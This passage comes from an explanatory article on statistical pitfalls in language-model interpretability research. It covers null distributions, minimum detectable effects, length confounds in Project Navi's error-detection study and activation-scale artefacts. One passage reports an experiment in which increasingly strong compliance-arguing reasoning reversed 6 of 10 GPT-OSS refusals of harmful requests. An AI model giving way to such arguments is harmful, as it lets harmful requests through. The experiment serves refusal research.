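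At OLMo-3's final token before the answer, the ratio was 14.7. A random direction with the same pattern of variation spreads its squared length over roughly 14.7 dimensions, so a three-dimensional subspace should capture about 3/14.7 of it. The typical score is the square root of that, 0.45, which is within the range of the positive controls. If the activations varied equally in 4,096 dimensions, the typical score would be only 0.027, and a score of 0.45 would be strong evidence.

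More data would not have fixed this, because the random directions would still score about 0.45. Reblitz-Richardson proposes using a position where activations vary in more directions, such as the tokens of the request, or using a different test.

### When almost every direction fits

The other failure came from the entry that accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream. Random directions with the same pattern of variation nearly all pointed along that entry, and so did part of the moral subspace. This raised the null's 95th percentile to 0.92, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3 at a position without this problem. A null this close to the maximum is saturated, leaving almost no room for a real effect to stand out.

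The participation ratio was 1.0. One entry with 59% of the variance can't explain a ratio that low by itself, because the ratio would be at least 1.9 if that entry varied independently of the others. Either other entries varied with it, or the two figures come from different samples.

To fix this, the programme standardised the activations by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This raised Qwen's ratio from 1.0 to 39. By the same rough formula, a typical random direction should then score about 0.28, which makes a real effect much easier to detect. In OLMo-3, which had no such dominant entry, the conclusions were the same with and without standardising. This is a useful check that standardising doesn't itself create the results.

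But standardising can also erase real structure. Suppose the true refusal direction is (10, 1), and the two entries have standard deviations of 10 and 1. The first entry accounts for 99% of the direction's squared length. After standardising, the direction is (1, 1) and the first entry accounts for only half. If the first entry varies so much because the model uses it for refusal, standardising understates its importance.

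Reblitz-Richardson compared standardising the activations with another remedy, removing the dominant entries. With standardised activations, the refusal direction scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10, which suggests that refusal overlaps with the moral subspace more than the controls do. With the dominant entries removed, the refusal direction scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55, which suggests the reverse. It would be wrong to choose a remedy because it gave the expected answer. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that a different position or prompt format is needed when the two remedies disagree.

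A rule that rejects every position with a low participation ratio would also make mistakes. It would have wrongly rejected one of the four models' positions, the last token before the answer in GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio there was 9.4, or 12.8 after standardising, both lower than OLMo-3's 14.7, but the positive controls scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so the test could still narrowly distinguish them from random directions. A low ratio is a good reason to look closely, but the decision should depend on how the positive controls compare with the null.

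### How large an effect could the test have missed?

A negative result means little unless the reader knows what the test could have found. The minimum detectable effect is the effect that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. Suppose a researcher removes a component from a model and compares its accuracy before and after on the same $n$ prompts. If a share $p_{\text{disc}}$ of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives the formula

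$$\mathrm{MDE} = (1.960+0.842)\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{n}}$$

The 1.960 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% probability. With 400 prompts, the minimum detectable effect is 4.4 percentage points if 10% of answers change and 8.9 points if 40% change. With 10% changing, the test would still find a real effect of 3.1 points about half the time, but a negative result would be weak evidence against an effect of that size.

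*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover when their tools fail silently, states that its negative results do not show equivalence. One comparison of 114 pairs found a difference of only 2.6 points between the two conditions, but the minimum detectable effect was 18 points.

The formula works only for simple comparisons. For a longer analysis, the researcher can plant an effect in the data and see whether the analysis finds it. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes software for finding patterns in genetic sequences, does this by keeping the real measurements and simulating labels that depend on five of them. It also runs the analysis on shuffled labels, which should give no findings. A researcher working with activations could simulate labels that depend on a chosen direction, then repeat the test with weaker effects until the analysis finds the planted effect only 80% of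 the time. That strength is the minimum detectable effect for the whole analysis, including any losses a formula would leave out.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how fine-tuning changed activations on a function-calling task as well as on general text. On function calling, the smallest change they could detect was about three times the effect they had seen on general text, and the measurement couldn't identify the fine-tuned models that served as positive controls. They therefore called the result uninformative and drew no conclusion from it.

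Reblitz-Richardson also requires researchers to report a detection limit with every negative result, but one of the programme's own conclusions seems too strong by that standard. In OLMo-3, the direction for refusing and the direction for judging a request morally had a cosine of 0.10, compared with a null of 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson takes such low values as a sign that the model actively separates the two. But 0.10 is well within the range that random directions would give. Even a cosine of 0.35 would not have stood out from chance, so the test could have missed a moderate link.

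A negative result from a small sample can look much more decisive than it is. In one of the programme's experiments, adding reasoning that argued for complying failed to change GPT-OSS's refusals in all seven attempts. When none of $n$ attempts succeeds, a common rule puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about $3/n$, or 43% for seven attempts. The programme later tried increasingly strong arguments, and the strongest reversed 6 of 10 refusals.

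Collecting more data helps only if the outcome has room to change. In another experiment, Llama-3.1 already refused 83–100% of the harmful requests, so an intervention meant to increase refusal could hardly raise the rate. The programme calculated from saved results that no practical number of extra requests would show whether it did. The intervention consistently changed the model's moral judgements, which showed that the intervention itself worked. The programme therefore cancelled the larger run and tested an intervention meant to reduce refusal, because the rate had room to fall.

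## When every check passed and the finding still failed

The day after navi-SAD passed its first three gates in March 2026, Project Navi reported a pilot study in which the tool's readings seemed to differ between a model's right and wrong answers. The project tested three versions of this claim, and all three failed, although nobody found a fault in the measuring code.

### A signal in 40 answers

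Project Navi's *Closed Case Study* (2026) describes the pilot. Mistral-7B answered 40 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Three reviewers judged each answer and, by majority vote, classified 28 as correct, 9 as incorrect and 3 as ambiguous. The project left out the ambiguous ones.

The simplest version of the claim was that the average reading over all layers and heads would differ between the two groups. The averages differed by only 0.006, on a baseline of about 0.30.

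The project then looked at how each head's readings changed from one token to the next. It took the differences between successive readings and calculated their permutation entropy, a measure of how irregular a series is. Any three consecutive values can be in one of six orders, such as lowest, middle, highest. If order $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the series, the entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

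A series that always rises scores 0, and one in which all six orders are equally common scores 1.

In 338 of Mistral's 1,024 heads, entropy differed between correct and incorrect answers by more than half a standard deviation in at least three variants of the analysis. Correct answers had the higher entropy 4.6 times as often as incorrect ones.

This result rests on only nine incorrect answers. With groups of 28 and 9, the standard error of the difference in means is about 0.38 standard deviations. By chance alone, nearly 200 of the 1,024 heads in a single variant would therefore differ by more than half a standard deviation. When the project shuffled the labels, the count ranged from 172 to 768 heads, and $p$ was 0.25.

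According to Project Navi's *Changelog* (2026), the project repeated the study with 400 questions on 28 March. This time three instances of Opus, an AI model, reviewed the answers and judged 282 correct and 68 incorrect. No head met the pilot's standard. Incorrect answers had the higher entropy in 83.4% of the comparisons, which was a weaker pattern in the opposite direction.

Even 83.4% is less striking than it seems, because the heads are not independent. If the readings from all 1,024 heads always rose and fell together, a single chance difference between the groups would make every head differ in the same direction.

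### Comparing answers of the same length

The correct and incorrect answers also differed in length, which can affect permutation entropy. In an extreme case, a series with only three sets of three consecutive values can show at most three of the six possible orders, so it can't score above 0.61 however irregular it is.

Answer length also affects the raw readings. In the pilot, they rose from about 0.24 to about 0.40 over the course of an answer in both groups. If a reading starts at 0.24 and rises by 0.001 per token, a 50-token answer averages about 0.265 and a 150-token answer about 0.315. That difference of about 0.05 is eight times the difference the project found between correct and incorrect answers.

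Project Navi attributes the climb to the denominator in linear attention, which grows as the text gets longer. This can't be the cause, because the denominator only rescales the output, and rescaling doesn't change the reading. More likely, linear attention spreads its weight over more and more tokens, while softmax attention can stay concentrated on a few.

A length-matched permutation test compares only answers of similar length. The version in Project Navi's *Module Reference* works roughly like this:

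1. Pair incorrect answers with correct ones, choosing the closest available match in number of tokens.
2. Measure the asymmetry between the two groups, using only the paired answers.
3. In each pair, swap the two labels with a probability of 50%, then measure the asymmetry again. Repeat this many times.
4. If $b$ of $w$ shuffles give an asymmetry at least as large as the real one, then $p = (b+1)/(w+1)$.

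Suppose entropy depends only on length and is 0.97 for short answers and 0.99 for long ones. If three of four correct answers are short and three of four incorrect answers are long, correct answers average 0.975 and incorrect ones average 0.985, which looks like an effect of correctness. But a correct and an incorrect answer of the same length have the same entropy.

The 1 in the formula counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that much published software omits the 1, which makes $p$ too small by about $1/w$ and sometimes exactly zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that the shuffles all differ from each other and from the real labelling.

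In the replication, $p$ was 0.96, so about 96% of the shuffles produced an asymmetry at least as large as the real one. Project Navi closed the study and now makes no claim that the tool detects errors or falsehoods.

The project also concludes that length fully explains the pattern, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. With 68 incorrect answers there can be at most 68 pairs, so matching dropped at least 214 of the 282 correct answers. The pattern may have disappeared because the sample was smaller, or it may have been chance to begin with. Repeating the analysis with random sets of the same number of correct answers, regardless of length, would help distinguish these explanations. If the pattern persisted in the random sets and disappeared only with length matching, length would be the likely cause.

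Length has misled other studies of model errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted hedging words such as "maybe" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems. The count predicted correctness with a score of 0.807, where 0.5 is guessing, but the score fell to 0.474 after correcting for length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of answer length could detect false answers about as well as elaborate methods, some of which use activations.

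### The redesigned fourth gate

After the three gates, Project Navi's *Roadmap* (2026) described the tool as "not yet verified to measure anything meaningful". The redesigned Gate 3 is meant to test this on artificial data, where the right answer is known.

Project Navi's *Open Problems* (2026) proposes 5 to 10 hidden Markov models. Each model moves at random between hidden states and outputs a 0 or a 1 at every step. Someone who sees only the output can keep a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is. In the simplest models, these estimates are isolated points, with a dimension of zero. In others, they form a fractal whose dimension follows from the model's design.

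The input to Mistral will be sequences of about 256 tokens from each process. The gate passes if the permutation entropy of heads in layers 15 to 21 has a significant rank correlation with the fractal dimension, judged against shuffled data. Keeping the sequences equal in length removes the problem that undermined the TruthfulQA study.

The plan still has weaknesses that the project could fix before running it:

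- It calls for permutation entropy over groups of 3 to 7 consecutive readings. Project Navi's own rule requires at least $2 \times D!$ readings for groups of $D$, which is 240 for groups of five but 1,440 for six and 10,080 for seven. A sequence of 256 tokens is too short for the last two.
- With five processes, there are only 120 possible orders, so a head has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the right order perfectly by luck. Layers 15 to 21 have 224 heads, and about two of them would do so. With ten processes, the chance for each head falls to about 1 in 3.6 million.
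- The choice of layers rests partly on where the pilot's heads clustered, and the pilot's result did not hold up.
- If the gate fails, nobody will know whether the tool missed the fractal structure or Mistral never represented it. Training a probe to read the estimates directly from the residual stream would help to separate the two.

A pass would show that the readings track the complexity of an artificial process. It wouldn't revive the claim about true and false answers.

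### A difference that came from the size of the activations

A tool can also compute a number correctly when that number depends on something the researcher hasn't considered. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied how firmly OLMo-2 1B represents moral content at 37 points in its training. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on each of 16 layers to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, then added random noise to the activations and recorded the lowest noise level at which the probe's accuracy fell below 60%.

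The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported that late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. But the typical size of an activation entry also grew about eightfold, from 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones, so noise of size 0.3 is more than twice the size of a typical entry in an early layer and less than a third of the size of one in a late layer.

When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to each layer's activations, the ratio fell to about 2, and at 8 of the 37 points in training the layers were no longer in the expected order. The paper had also reported that noise tolerance declined later in training, from 18.3 to 4.7. With scaled noise, it stayed essentially flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim the remaining twofold difference is real either, because the layers also differ in how their variation is spread across directions.

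Checks on the hooks could not have found this problem, because the activations were correct. A simple test with a known answer would have found it. If the researcher multiplies one layer's activations by eight and retrains the probe, the information in the activations stays the same, but their noise tolerance rises about eightfold.

Reblitz-Richardson's methods paper reports that someone noticed the error after publication, while rereading the results without the context of the earlier work. Neither the written protocol nor many rereadings during the project had caught it. The paper also mistakenly says the late layers had looked more fragile, when the original claim was that they were more robust.

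The correction may not go far enough, because training can change the scale of a layer's activations. The revised paper recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within one layer because it treats the scale there as fixed. But in one of its comparisons between fine-tuned models, one model's activations were about 10% smaller than the others', and correcting for this removed about two-thirds of the difference in noise tolerance. The remaining difference was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. Researchers should therefore measure the scale in every comparison, including within a layer.

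In another experiment, the same programme got a misleading result because of the layer it chose. The experiment swapped activations between paired requests that differed in how harmful they were. At layer 16, Llama-3.1 seemed much easier to push into refusing than out of it, with an asymmetry score of 0.82. At layer 12, the score was −0.28 and not clearly different from zero. Llama's answer was largely determined before layer 16, so swapping activations there was too late to show what the answer depended on.

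### Clean engineering and unreliable readings

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) is a good example of an unreliable measurement with flawless records. Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model could judge from part of an arithmetic solution whether the final answer would be right. Both of their preregistered campaigns ended when the model failed its tests as a measuring instrument. They measured only models' outputs, so their study provides no evidence about activations.

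In one campaign, all 3,312 requests returned a response. Repeating a request changed the model's estimated probability by a median of 0.007, within the limit of 0.03. But when Zhu and Zhang used those probabilities to rank four solutions, the median rank correlation between repeats was 0.40, below the required 0.90.

This happened because the four solutions were all right or all wrong in about 84% of tasks, which left nothing to rank. The smallest gap between two solutions' scores had a median of 0.0000000003, so tiny variations could change their order. Researchers who rank attention heads could have the same problem. Every head's score may be stable to within 1% while the order of the top ten changes from run to run, so they should compare the gaps between neighbouring scores with the noise band before reporting a ranking.

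In the other campaign, the model had to rank ten solutions. Identical requests sent a day later gave exactly the same ranking in 78 of 100 cases, but the plan required 99%. In later tests, agreement was almost the same within a day (0.805) as between days (0.800), so the overnight wait was not the cause. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that neither pass mark was achievable.

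### How many faults did the checks miss?

Reblitz-Richardson has no estimate of how many errors went unnoticed, and neither does anyone else who reports only the ones they caught.

Researchers can partly measure how well their checks catch faults by planting some. A colleague secretly adds 20 realistic faults, such as swapping two attention heads or shifting a layer, and the researcher runs the usual checks. If the checks catch 15, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 89%. This rate applies only to the kinds of fault the colleague thought of, so it would not cover the effect of activation size if the colleague had overlooked it too.

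To estimate how many unexpected faults remain, two people can audit the work separately. If one finds 10 faults, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is $10 \times 8 / 4 = 20$. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both people tend to notice the same obvious faults.

### When strict checks discard real effects

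Strict rules can reject good measurements, as Reblitz-Richardson's rule about low-dimensional positions would have done for GPT-OSS-20B. A pass mark can also be stricter than the claim requires. In Zhu and Zhang's 100 repeated requests, the top-ranked solution stayed the same 95 times, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings were unchanged. A study that used only the top choice would not need identical rankings of all ten solutions. Zhu and Zhang were right not to change the measure after seeing the results, but it would have been better to choose one that matched the claim from the start.

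Controlling for length can also remove part of a real effect. If a model writes more when it is unsure, length partly reflects its uncertainty, so matching on length hides some of what the researcher is looking for.

Good signals often survive controls for answer length or question difficulty. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided answers into four groups by length and compared a detector that uses a model's internal signals with an external judge. The detector scored 0.955 to 0.980 across the groups and beat the judge in each. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty. But they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty can't explain the result.

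The best way to avoid being too strict is to treat a failed check as leaving the question open. The researcher can keep the data, report the failure and look for a better test, without claiming the effect is absent.

### Which checks to run every time

Most exploratory ideas fail, and validating each one fully would take longer than trying it. Retraining models or testing several types of processor can wait until a result looks worth publishing. The checks below take so little effort that they are rarely worth skipping.

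| Check | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Run the plain model twice on a short fixed text and compare the logits | One more forward pass |
| Run it again with the tool installed | One more forward pass |
| Count the records and print the tokens at a few captured positions | Seconds |
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis | No model runs |
| Predict the outcome from answer length alone, and by always guessing the commonest label | No model runs |
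| Compare the size of the activations across the layers or models in the study | No model runs if the activations are saved |

In Project Navi's replication, 81% of the answers were labelled correct, so a detector with 80% accuracy would have done worse than always guessing "correct".

Researchers can easily put off a check that takes little work, as this project did. Two days after the pilot, its roadmap described the count of 338 heads as "meaningless without a null distribution" but ranked the shuffling test seventh among its priorities, even though the test needed only readings that the project had already saved.
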